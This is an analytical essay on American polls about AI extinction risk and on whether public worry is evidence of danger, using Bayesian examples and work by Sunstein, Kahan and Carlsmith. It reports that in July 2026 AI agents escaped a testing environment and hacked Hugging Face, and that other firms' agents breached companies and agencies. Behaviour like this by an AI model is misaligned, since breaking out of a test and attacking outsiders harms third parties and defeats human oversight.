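The broadest totals range from 27% to 73%, but the share of people giving the strongest answer ranges from 27% to 38%. Most of the disagreement between the headlines therefore comes from people who have only some concern or see only some risk, and from whether the pollster offered them an answer that counted toward the total.

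Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably tell Politico's pollsters that the risk is moderate, or even significant, because the outcome would be so terrible. For the same reason, she could tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned. But she would have to tell The Argument that extinction is not likely. With the same belief throughout, she would count towards the 63% and the 73% but not the 27%.

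"Concerned" can also describe a mild feeling. In YouGov (2026), a spring survey of 1,099 American citizens, people chose every word that described how they felt about advances in AI. While 54% chose "cautious" and 47% chose "concerned", only 23% chose "scared", the same share as chose "hopeful". More people expected AI to have negative effects on society (46%) than on their own lives (28%), a pattern also found for global warming.

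Most people who expected extinction did not treat it as an urgent political problem. In The Argument's poll, 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as one of their two most important issues. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and named AI, out of the 6% who named it. Roughly a third of those who named AI therefore thought extinction likely, which is hardly more than among voters in general, and rounding makes even that difference uncertain. The rest may have been thinking of jobs or data centres. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives.

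### Did the break-ins cause the worry?

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, acknowledged that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) mentions further breaches by major technology firms' agents, which affected private companies, research institutions and several government agencies. *Politico* (Kommersant, 2026), a Russian newspaper's report on the Politico poll, lists the attack on Hugging Face among the reasons for alarm.

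That is plausible, and the polls of September and October came soon after the news. But concern about AI was already growing. In June, before the disclosure, 73% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that they were worried about the increased use of AI, up from 68% in 2023 (Lange and Rozen, 2026, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*). Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a survey in late June, found that Americans had become more concerned over the years and that young adults' concern was still climbing. Worry might have kept rising without the break-ins, so a higher figure in September doesn't show that they added to it.

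There was also other AI news between June and September. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), Public First was collecting its answers just as warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic, another AI company, made headlines. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a call to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed with him. President Trump dismissed such fears. Respondents who told Politico that AI might destroy humanity could have been thinking of the hacking, of Amodei or of neither. About half of the respondents thought that AI leaders who gave such warnings believed them, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

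Different polls can't be compared to measure change over time, because their questions differ. The Argument found in June that 27% of registered voters thought extinction was likely, while ABC found in October that 33% of all adults thought the risk was high. The six-point difference doesn't show that more people had come to expect extinction.

The best comparison comes from a question Quinnipiac repeated. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. At the end of September the figures were 53% and 34%. The break-ins do not appear to have made people gloomier about AI in their own lives. They may still have increased fear of extinction, but Quinnipiac's September release gives no earlier figure to compare.

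Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried about AI in their daily lives in April 2023 and again in June, shortly after prominent figures in AI had signed the statement on extinction. The share who were not worried at all fell from 27% to 24%. A randomly chosen June respondent had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent, where 50% would mean no change. The widely reported warning had little or no effect on this everyday worry.

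Pollsters could get closer to an answer by asking people whether they had heard of the break-ins and asking them the same extinction question before and after. Even then, people who follow AI news probably differ from people who don't, and would also be more likely to hear about Amodei.

If the break-ins did raise worry, some of the increase was reasonable, since people learned that AI agents could escape from a test and attack outsiders. Some may also have come from how easy the break-ins were to bring to mind. Respondents to the ABC poll at least distinguished between harms that have happened and one that hasn't. While 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, less than half as many saw a high risk of extinction.

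### Liberals and conservatives

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives. The danger is the same for both groups, since human extinction would kill liberals and conservatives alike.

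Other polls suggest a similar change. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 4,415 adults in May 2023, 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 agreed that AI could threaten humankind, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters, according to BusinessWorld. In Politico's poll three years later, 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Kamala Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk. The more worried group had changed from Trump voters to Democratic voters, though the exact reversal of the percentages is partly a coincidence because the questions were different.

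| Measure | Conservatives, Republicans or Trump voters | Liberals, Democrats or Biden or Harris voters |
|---|---|---|
| AI could threaten humankind, 2023 (BusinessWorld) | 70% | 60% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, 2023 (YouGov) | 45% | 42% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, 2026 (YouGov) | 44% | 61% |
| At least a moderate risk, September 2026 (Anadolu Agency) | 60% | 70% |
| High risk of extinction, October 2026 (ABC News) | 24% | 40% |

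Liberals and conservatives began at nearly the same level of worry, so they can't both have reacted correctly to the same news. Either liberals, whose worry rose by 19 percentage points over those three years, reacted too much, or conservatives reacted too little, or both. Something other than the danger therefore affected the worry of at least one group.

Politics is an obvious possible explanation. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and says the United States must keep its lead over China. People who trust him have some reason to discount the warnings, and people who distrust him may be more inclined to believe them because he rejects them. The two groups may also follow different news. The group of people who call themselves liberal also changed somewhat between 2023 and 2026. If worried young people joined it, its average would rise even if nobody changed their mind. YouGov's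 four percentages aren't enough to separate these explanations.

The size of the partisan split varies across answers and polls. Blaze Media reports that 17% of both Trump and Harris voters in the Politico poll thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Nearly all of the gap came from people who called the risk "significant" (17% of Trump voters and 26% of Harris voters). CBS News and YouGov polled 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and views did not closely follow age or party. The difference may come from the questions, since someone can worry about AI harming people without thinking it might kill everyone.

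Democrats and Republicans differ more clearly on slowing AI down than on extreme pessimism. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports a late September poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast. Pointer gives the figure as 76% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans. Opinions about speed also reflect views on jobs, regulation and competition with China, so they are an even less direct sign of how likely someone thinks extinction is.

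### Who else worries

Age, sex and politics help little in predicting how much a person worries about AI. Clearer Thinking, which runs studies on how people think, tried to predict overall concern about AI from such characteristics, and its model explained only 8% of the variation between people. Only being a woman and being more spiritual had more than negligible effects, and both were small. The study found no significant effect of political alignment.

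In the 2023 Reuters and Ipsos poll, 32% of evangelical Christians strongly agreed that AI presents risks to humanity, compared with 24% of non-evangelical Christians. Some evangelicals may already believe that the world will end in a catastrophe, so the idea that AI could cause it would not seem strange to them. But the poll doesn't show whether that belief explains the difference.

In YouGov's 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. The young were also more likely to think that humanity would probably end within ten years from any cause (30% against 13%), so part of their worry about AI may reflect a more general pessimism. Yet they were just as likely as older people to be concerned about nuclear weapons and world war. The age gap in concern about extinction in general (62% against 29%) was also larger than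 the gap in how likely people thought it was. Different estimates of the risk seem to explain only part of the difference in feeling between age groups.

In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, adults aged 18 to 24 were the age group most likely to disagree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, although a majority of them still agreed. They may have thought other problems were more pressing.

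People with more experience of AI tend to worry more about it. In 2023, 37% of Americans who never used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 63% of those who used them somewhat or very often. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (69% and 70%), so the users were not simply more anxious people. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a survey from the end of 2024 in which 36% of all adults, but 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI, were concerned about it ending the human race.

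This finding doesn't fit well with the theory that people dread new technologies because they don't understand them. People who use AI may have seen how capable it is, which would make their worry some evidence about the risk. But they are probably also younger, and people already fascinated or alarmed by AI may be more likely to try it and read about it. People who say they know a great deal about AI may also know less than they claim.

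Worry about extinction has not risen steadily. YouGov found 46% in the spring of 2023, higher than the 36% in late 2024. If the two figures are comparable, people became less worried while AI systems became more capable. The many warnings in the spring of 2023, including an open letter signed by more than 1,000 technology leaders, may have raised concern for a while.

People who see more risk in AI also tend to see less benefit, a pattern found earlier in ratings of nuclear power and pesticides. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to see a high risk of extinction in the ABC poll, and more likely to say that AI was good for society. Among Republicans, 51% called it good, while 63% of Democrats called it bad. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about its other effects. A general liking or dislike of AI would produce both patterns, but so would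 reasoning about its effects.

CBS News reports that most Americans worried about AI harming people and also thought it could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. A general dislike of AI can't easily explain that combination.

### What AI researchers and other insiders estimate

Rethink Priorities compared the public's answers with expert estimates, citing a survey of AI researchers whose median chance of extinction was around 5–10%. The public's median was higher, at 15%, but its most common answer was lower, at about 1%. Rethink Priorities concluded that the public was not obviously out of step. That is true, but partly because the comparison is loose. The typical American's estimate is higher or lower than the researchers' depending on whether "typical" means the median or the most common answer.

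The best-known individual estimates vary even more widely. In a collection by the blogger Scott Alexander, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put the chance at 2% and the philosopher William MacAskill at 3%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, put it above 90%. Moving from 2% (odds of 49 to 1 against extinction) to 90% (9 to 1 in favour) would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 441. These people have all read and argued about AI at length, so their disagreement can hardly come from some of them knowing of evidence that strong and others not.

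Business leaders have been asked vaguer questions and sound more alarmed. Reason, an American magazine, describes a survey of 119 people at a meeting of chief executives at Yale in June 2023, in which 42% thought AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. That is a far shorter period than Rethink Priorities gave the public, but again, people can agree that something "could" happen while thinking it unlikely.

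The researchers' median also depends on the question asked, which is one reason to quote it as a range. Researchers have no more experience of an AI catastrophe than the people who answer YouGov surveys, but they understand the systems better and can judge which arguments about them are mistaken. Their estimates can still reflect worry, and surveys would have to measure researchers' feelings as well as ask for a probability to find out how much.

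## Whether worry about AI is evidence that catastrophe is likely

Readers of these polls have to decide whether other people's worry should raise their own estimate of the danger. Scholars of law, psychology and philosophy have argued for more than twenty years about how much weight public fear deserves, mostly using examples such as pesticides, guns and nuclear waste. Some of their arguments are about how likely a harm is, and others are about what people should do about it, however likely it is.

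### Fear as a source of error

Sunstein makes the best-known case against trusting fear. In the shock and arsenic experiments, people with strong feelings about a harm responded only weakly to how likely it was. If someone fears a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 almost as much as a risk of 1 in 100,000, an observer can hardly tell from the fear alone which risk the person faces.

In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein recommended giving decisions about risk to expert agencies that politicians can't easily overrule, and having them weigh costs against benefits. Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, adds that people err in both directions, sometimes fearing things that pose little danger and sometimes neglecting serious risks. He blames bounded rationality, the limits on how much information people can gather and think through.

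Fear still matters to Sunstein for other reasons. It is unpleasant and causes further costs, so he argues in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003) that governments should reduce even unjustified fear when the benefits exceed the costs. He suggests in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that fear can also be useful, since people who neglect a danger may stop thinking about the odds and protect themselves if someone gets them to focus on the worst outcome. But someone must first work out, without relying on fear, that the danger deserves attention.

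Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe with much confidence. Toxicologists can study people who have drunk arsenic, but no agency has comparable data on AI catastrophe, and the best-known individual estimates run from 2% to above 90%. This doesn't make fear a better guide, since people's fear doesn't become more sensitive to the odds just because the odds are unknown. But Sunstein's alternative, deferring to experts, helps much less with AI than with arsenic.

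### Worry as a judgment about values

The legal scholar Dan Kahan, Slovic and two others reviewed Sunstein's book for the Harvard Law Review in *Fear of Democracy* (2005). They objected that Sunstein had ignored cultural cognition, people's tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit their cultural worldview. A theory that contrasts a fearful public with level-headed experts can't easily explain why the public is so bitterly divided over guns or climate change, or why experts disagree too.

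*Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* (Kahan, 2008) draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who calls emotions "judgments of value". Grief is the fitting response when someone we value dies, and fear when someone we value is threatened. Kahan thinks that people similarly use their emotions to perceive which attitude to a risk fits their values. Damasio's patients with brain damage, who understood the card game but kept going back to the losing decks, had lost an ability of this kind.

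He then offers a different explanation for several supposed errors, including probability neglect. Some opponents of gun control worry more about being defenceless than about being shot, and they keep worrying about it when shootings seem to become more common. In research by Kahan's group, 87% of opponents of stricter gun control agreed that it would be wrong to stop law-abiding people from owning guns for self-protection even if gun control greatly reduced crime. These people may understand the odds and object to gun control for other reasons.

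People also draw opposite lessons from the same vivid event. After a school shooting, some dwell on the dead children and conclude that guns are more dangerous than they had thought. Others dwell on the staff, who could not bring their own guns to school, and conclude that gun control is more dangerous than they had thought. A vivid event can therefore increase worry in both groups without showing which danger has grown.

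Kahan, Slovic and three colleagues tested this account against Sunstein's by asking people about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials and devices. About 80% had heard little or nothing about it, but close to 90% had an opinion on whether its risks would outweigh its benefits. Feelings mattered more among people who already knew something about nanotechnology and among those who received information before answering. We would expect the opposite if people consulted their feelings only because they lacked information.

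Kahan says the study is far from conclusive. Well-informed people may have had time to form both a firm feeling and a firm opinion, so the two matched more closely without either causing the other. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that people will stop relying on feelings about AI once they learn more about it.

Sunstein replied that cultural cognition is mostly a product of bounded rationality, partly because people rely on those around them. He wrote that officials should respect people's values, but that it is "hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact". Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that worldviews shape the judgments of experts as well as the public, and that a democracy can't simply dismiss the public's view as a failure of reasoning.

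A decade later, *Is cultural cognition an instance of "bounded rationality"?* (Kahan, 2016) reported evidence that careful thinking doesn't cure the problem. In several studies, the people most inclined to slow, effortful reasoning were the most divided over climate change, fracking and carrying concealed handguns. In experiments, they used their skill to find evidence for their side and explain away the rest. Kahan considers this rational for an individual, because one person's opinion about climate change won't alter the climate, but a person may lose friends by holding an opinion they reject.

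People can have good social reasons to worry about AI, but worry that arises this way is weaker evidence about the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a woman worries about AI because her friends distrust technology companies and sharing their worry is part of belonging to the group. She may have good reasons to side with them, but she would worry about as much if the chance of catastrophe were 1% as if it were 20%, so her worry has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Worry has risen among American liberals since 2023 while staying level among conservatives, and this rise may partly reflect the same social motive.

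Kahan and Slovic's side has a stronger case when the question is what to do. In Kahan's example, some people object to nuclear waste partly because they think leaving a permanent poison for later generations would reflect badly on their society. An economist does not answer this objection by including in the calculation the chance that those generations will find a solution.

Philosophers have made a similar argument about consent. Sabine Roeser, who works on the ethics of technology, holds that emotions such as indignation and sympathy help people notice when a risk is unfair. *Risk and Emotion*, an encyclopedia article, describes someone whose neighbourhood gets a chemical plant that nobody told them about. Their anger is reasonable, and it should subside only if someone gives them good reasons to bear the risk. A person who said the company had violated their rights but they didn't care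 would seem confused. *Uncertainty, Risk and Moral Emotions*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, criticises much research on risk for treating reason and emotion as opposites, so that the public's views count as irrational simply because they are emotional.

The neighbour's anger is evidence that the company behaved badly, but not that the plant will explode, because the neighbour would be just as angry if the plant were well built. The same is true of anger that a few companies are taking risks with AI on everybody's behalf. Two people can agree that the chance of catastrophe is 1%, and one may accept it for the sake of new medicines while the other refuses because nobody asked her. She may well be right to refuse, but her anger isn't evidence that the chance is above 1%.

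### Knowledge that people can't put into words

Worry could also be useful evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. An experienced mechanic may feel uneasy about the sound of an engine before she can say what is wrong with it. Her unease draws on her experience of hundreds of engines, and a customer would be foolish to ignore it just because she can't yet explain it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about the risk from AI, warns in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) that a person's gut can be smarter than their head, and that people who try to talk others out of their gut feelings may be trying to get past a useful defence.

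The mechanic's feeling is reliable because she has repeatedly found out whether she was right about an engine. Damasio's healthy card players had likewise learned by losing money on the bad decks. An engineer who has tested AI systems for years has had some of this feedback. She may sense that a new model is likely to ignore its instructions before she can show that it does, and her colleagues should listen. But she has had no such feedback about catastrophes, so her unease is good evidence about how the model will behave and much weaker evidence that its behaviour will end in extinction. She needs an argument to connect the two, and other people can examine that argument.

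Real events can also raise worry, as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face may have done. Worry that follows such an event contains some information, even when most worried people could not describe the event accurately.

People need to know roughly where their worry came from to use it as evidence. The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed that people treat their feelings as information. When asked to judge something complicated, they base their answer on how they feel about it, unless they have reason to think the feeling comes from somewhere else.

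In a 1983 study, Schwarz and Clore had interviewers telephone students on sunny or rainy days and ask how happy and satisfied they were with their lives. Students gave lower ratings on rainy days. When the interviewer first drew their attention to the weather, the rainy-day ratings were nearly as high as the sunny-day ones. Students seem to have realised that the rain explained their low mood, and stopped treating the mood as information about their lives. On sunny days, mentioning the weather made little difference, perhaps because people feel less need to explain a good mood.

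The study was small, and the effect of weather may be weaker than it suggests. In 2013, Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless reported no reliable link between the day's weather and life satisfaction among more than a million Americans. But the students' correction was sensible whatever the size of the effect. Someone who feels uneasy about AI after a bad night's sleep should likewise discount the feeling, unless the unease comes from something relevant, such as a report on the Hugging Face break-in.

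The sources of most worry about AI are harder to identify. A student on the telephone could look out of the window and see the rain, but a person who has watched science fiction since childhood, read a few articles and recently argued with a frightened friend can't observe how much each contributed. Even knowing that a worry came from a film doesn't settle whether it is evidence of danger, because the film may present an argument that is also in the technical literature.

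### What worry adds to an estimate of 10%

The size of the effect matters as much as its existence, and arithmetic with illustrative numbers shows what size is plausible. The starting point is an observer who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9.

Suppose an observer who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10% learns that a colleague is very worried about AI. Suppose also that 60% of people like the colleague would be very worried if catastrophe were coming, and 40% if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 1.5:9 and the estimate increases to about 14%. If the figures were 55% and 50%, the ratio would be 1.1 and the estimate would rise only to about 11%.

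The lower ratio is probably closer to the truth for an ordinary member of the public. Catastrophe has not happened, so worry today is evidence of a dangerous future only if people are responding to signs that are already visible. The studies of headlines, vivid stories and question wording found many influences that would affect worry whether the future is dangerous or safe.

We can multiply the ratios for ten worried people together only if each person's worry is independent of the others', given whether the danger is real. If so, ten ratios of 1.5 multiply to about 58, which would raise the estimate from 10% to 86.5%.

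People who read the same news are not independent sources of evidence. Suppose a frightening story is 1.5 times as likely to appear if the danger is real, and everyone who reads it starts to worry. Their worry then shows only that the story appeared, so the combined ratio is still 1.5 and the estimate is still 14%, whether ten people read it or a million.

The limit holds even if people react to the story differently. Suppose the story has a 60% chance of appearing if the danger is real and a 40% chance if not, and that 90% of people worry if it appears and 30% if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio for one worried person is then about 1.2. Multiplying the ratios for ten worried people would raise the estimate to 45%. The correct estimate is again 14%, because ten worried people make it nearly certain that the story appeared, and its appearance has a ratio of only 1.5.

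| What the observer learns | Combined ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One person is worried (ratio 1.1) | 1.1 | 11% |
| One person is worried (ratio 1.5) | 1.5 | 14% |
| Ten people are worried, wrongly treated as independent | 58 | 86.5% |
| Ten people are worried because of three unrelated sources (1.5 each) | 3.4 | 27% |
| Ten people are worried because of the same story | 1.5 | 14% |

When a poll finds that millions of people are worried, the strength of that evidence therefore depends on how many separate sources of information lie behind the worry, not on how many people share it. Pollsters rarely ask about those sources.

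An observer who already knows the sources of other people's worry learns even less from it. Suppose she has read a full account of the July break-in and judges that it was twice as likely to happen if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Her estimate rises from 10% to about 18%. Then she hears that her neighbours are worried about the break-in too. If she applies a ratio of 1.5 for their worry, she reaches 25%, but she has counted the same event twice. Her neighbours would be worried about the break-in whether or not catastrophe is coming, so she should stay at 18%.

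Other people's worry can still add evidence in two situations. Someone inside an AI company may know things she isn't free to reveal, and her worry is then the only sign of them that outsiders can see. Or a person with good judgment may have read the same arguments as the observer and come away more worried, which is a reason to check whether the observer has underrated any of those arguments. In the second case, the best response is to ask which argument caused the worry. Once the observer has understood and weighed that argument, the worry adds little further evidence.

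### One level of worry, many probabilities

The strength of a person's worry can't be converted into a probability, even if their feelings are perfectly in proportion to the danger. Some people try to do this, treating "very worried" as if it meant something like 30%.

Suppose a man's worry about a disaster depends only on expected deaths, which is the chance of the disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. A 1 in 1,000 chance that AI kills all 8 billion people gives 8 million expected deaths. So do a 10% chance of a disaster that kills 80 million and an 80% chance of one that kills 10 million. He would be equally worried in all three cases. An observer who knows how worried he is, but not which disaster he has in mind, could be wrong about the probability by a factor of 800.

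Holding the disaster constant would make worry a better guide to its probability if people's feelings followed the odds closely. The payments in the shock experiment suggest that feelings can follow the odds too loosely for this to work. On the decision-weight curve that fits those payments, an offer of about $7 to avoid the shock corresponds to a 1% chance of receiving it, and an offer only 10% higher corresponds to a chance of about 7.5%. A bad mood or a differently worded question could easily raise an offer by 10%, and anyone who inferred the probability from that offer would overstate it more than sevenfold.

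People worry more about risks they didn't consent to or can't control, even when the odds and the number of deaths are the same. This makes worry an even weaker guide to probability. An estimate of probability has to come from something else, such as asking people directly how likely they think a catastrophe is, or an argument about the risk itself.

### Explaining worry away

Even if worry is weak evidence of danger, it does not follow that the danger is unreal. Some people argue that AI is not dangerous because the worry comes from sources such as *The Terminator*, a taste for apocalyptic stories, or companies that benefit when people think their products are powerful. Philosophers call this a debunking argument because it challenges a belief by explaining its origin.

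Suppose the explanation is entirely correct, and people would worry just as much whether or not AI was dangerous. Their worry then has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it isn't evidence for or against danger. An observer who had raised her estimate from 10% to 14% because of it should go back to 10%, but no lower.

Worry would support an estimate below 10% only if it were more common in a safe world than in a dangerous one. This could happen if worry about AI led people to demand precautions that prevented the disaster. But anyone who used this argument to dismiss the worry would be conceding that it was useful.

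Debunking a feeling undermines an estimate more when the estimate was based only on that feeling. Suppose a man puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% because that feels right, then learns that the feeling came from a film he saw as a boy. He now has to ask what he would think without the feeling, and he may not know until he has looked at some arguments. His estimate might then fall to 2%, or rise.

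If people who are anxious by temperament are the most likely to study AI catastrophe, they have probably spent more effort looking for reasons to expect it than reasons to doubt it. The existence of many alarming arguments would then be weaker evidence that catastrophe is likely. This is a good reason to look harder for objections, but not to ignore the arguments, since an anxious person can still make a sound one.

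Calm can also have causes unrelated to how likely catastrophe is. Weber attributed the early calm about climate change to most people knowing the danger only from descriptions, and that explanation applies almost unchanged to AI catastrophe. Some calm people also work for AI companies or own shares in them. If worry can be dismissed because films and temperament explain it, then calm can be dismissed in the same way, and both observers are back at their prior.

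A record without disasters is also weak evidence of safety when each step carries only a small risk. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with weapons for Ukraine. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, is the kind of leader who has a 2% chance of responding to each new Western weapon with a nuclear strike, and a 50% chance that he would never do so. After three new weapons and no strike, the probability that he is the more dangerous kind should fall only to 48.5%. People who say that the earlier warnings all proved false are right that no strike followed, but this should hardly change their estimate of the risk from the next weapon.

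The weapons example also works with AI models. If a dangerous future carries a 2% chance of catastrophe with each new model, an observer who thinks that future is 10% likely should lower that estimate to about 9.5% after three models arrive without a catastrophe. The public may have become much less worried by then.

### Worry that arrives only up close

People can also expect to become more worried later, and Carlsmith thinks this should affect what they believe now. He noticed that many people become much more worried about catastrophe when an impressive new AI model appears. That makes sense if the model surprised them. If they already expected AI to improve at about that pace, they had the information before the model appeared and were failing to use it.

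Carlsmith offers himself as an example. He laughed when he first heard about the risk in 2013. He soon took the arguments seriously but had trouble picturing the danger. He associated nuclear war with burning cities, but AI catastrophe with tiny robots that he could not really imagine. He felt more worried when he used the chatbots of 2022 and 2023, although he had long expected such systems. Like most people in Weber's account of global warming, he had known about a danger from descriptions without feeling it.

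His worked example concerns GPT-6, a model that was then years away. A person is 80% sure that it will be "scary smart". If it is, he will put the chance of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. His estimate today should be the average of those two numbers, weighted by how likely each case is:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

But GPT-6 is far off and hard to picture, so he guesses that he would say only 20% if it turned out scary smart, which puts his estimate today at 18%. Somebody could exploit this by offering him $30 for a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. The sale would go through only if GPT-6 is scary smart. He would agree, because he expects the ticket to be worth $20 to him by then. If GPT-6 does turn out scary smart, he will be frightened, think the ticket is worth $50, and have to sell it for $30.

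Carlsmith had made a similar mistake in print. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if the systems are built. He realised that if he actually faced machines more capable than people in science, strategy and persuasion, he would be far more frightened than an 8% chance implied. Soon afterwards he more than doubled his estimate.

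The mathematics behind this limits how much more worried anyone can expect to become. If today's probability is p, and q is the chance that it will one day be at least x times as large, then p must be at least q × xp, so q can't exceed 1/x. Nobody should think their estimate is more than 50% likely to double, or more than 10% likely to grow tenfold.

The limit is strict for people who are nearly certain. Carlsmith applies it to a figure from the philosopher David Thorstad, a sceptic who put the danger at 1 in 5 million, though he doubts that such estimates make sense. Anyone who accepts that estimate should be 99.99% sure that they will never see evidence that raises it to 0.2%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should think there is less than a 1% chance that they will ever drop to 99%.

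People may still expect some increase in worry. Katja Grace, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith credits with several of his examples, imagines a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. A tenth of such waterfalls are deadly, so the chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. Most likely there will be no sign, and the chance of dying will rise to 10%. The passengers can predict that they will probably become more worried and that they will probably survive. A person who thinks advanced AI is likely and catastrophe unlikely can also expect to become more worried, but only slightly. If a passenger's estimate rises from 8% to 50% when no sign appears, he either learned something else on the way or was wrong at the start.

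This doesn't show whether the frightened estimate is the better one. The man in the GPT-6 example has two inconsistent estimates, 18% now and 50% later, and he can fix this by raising the first or distrusting the second. Carlsmith raises this objection himself with the example of someone with a phobia of flying. She knows that a crash will seem much more likely once she is on the plane, but she should not raise her estimate today for that reason. After September 11, many Americans might have done better to trust the estimate they would have given a month earlier.

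Carlsmith usually trusts his later self, because that self will have seen more. He thinks a soldier knows things about casualties that a journalist with the correct figures does not. But the soldier's advantage is in knowing how terrible a casualty is. The journalist may still have the more accurate count, and estimating the probability of catastrophe is more like counting casualties than knowing how terrible they are. People who see an advanced AI system up close may learn how much is at stake without learning anything about the odds. The experiments on vivid stories about AI give some reason for caution here, since people became slightly more concerned after reading about one victim than after reading more informative figures.

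Closeness can also dull fear, because people get used to things quickly. Carlsmith describes watching AI systems do what had once seemed alarming and feeling little, because he was still in the same apartment with the same sore back. He also reports that his concern swings from day to day. Grace attributes such swings to people being able to hold only some of the evidence in mind at once, so their answer depends on which part they are thinking of when asked.

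People can check whether a new AI model has given them evidence or only a vivid experience by writing down beforehand what they expect it to be able to do, and what probability of catastrophe each result would justify. If the model performs as they predicted and fear still doubles their estimate, its performance doesn't explain the change. Either they chose the original estimate carelessly or their fear is stronger than the reasons for it, and they will have to go back to the arguments to find out which.
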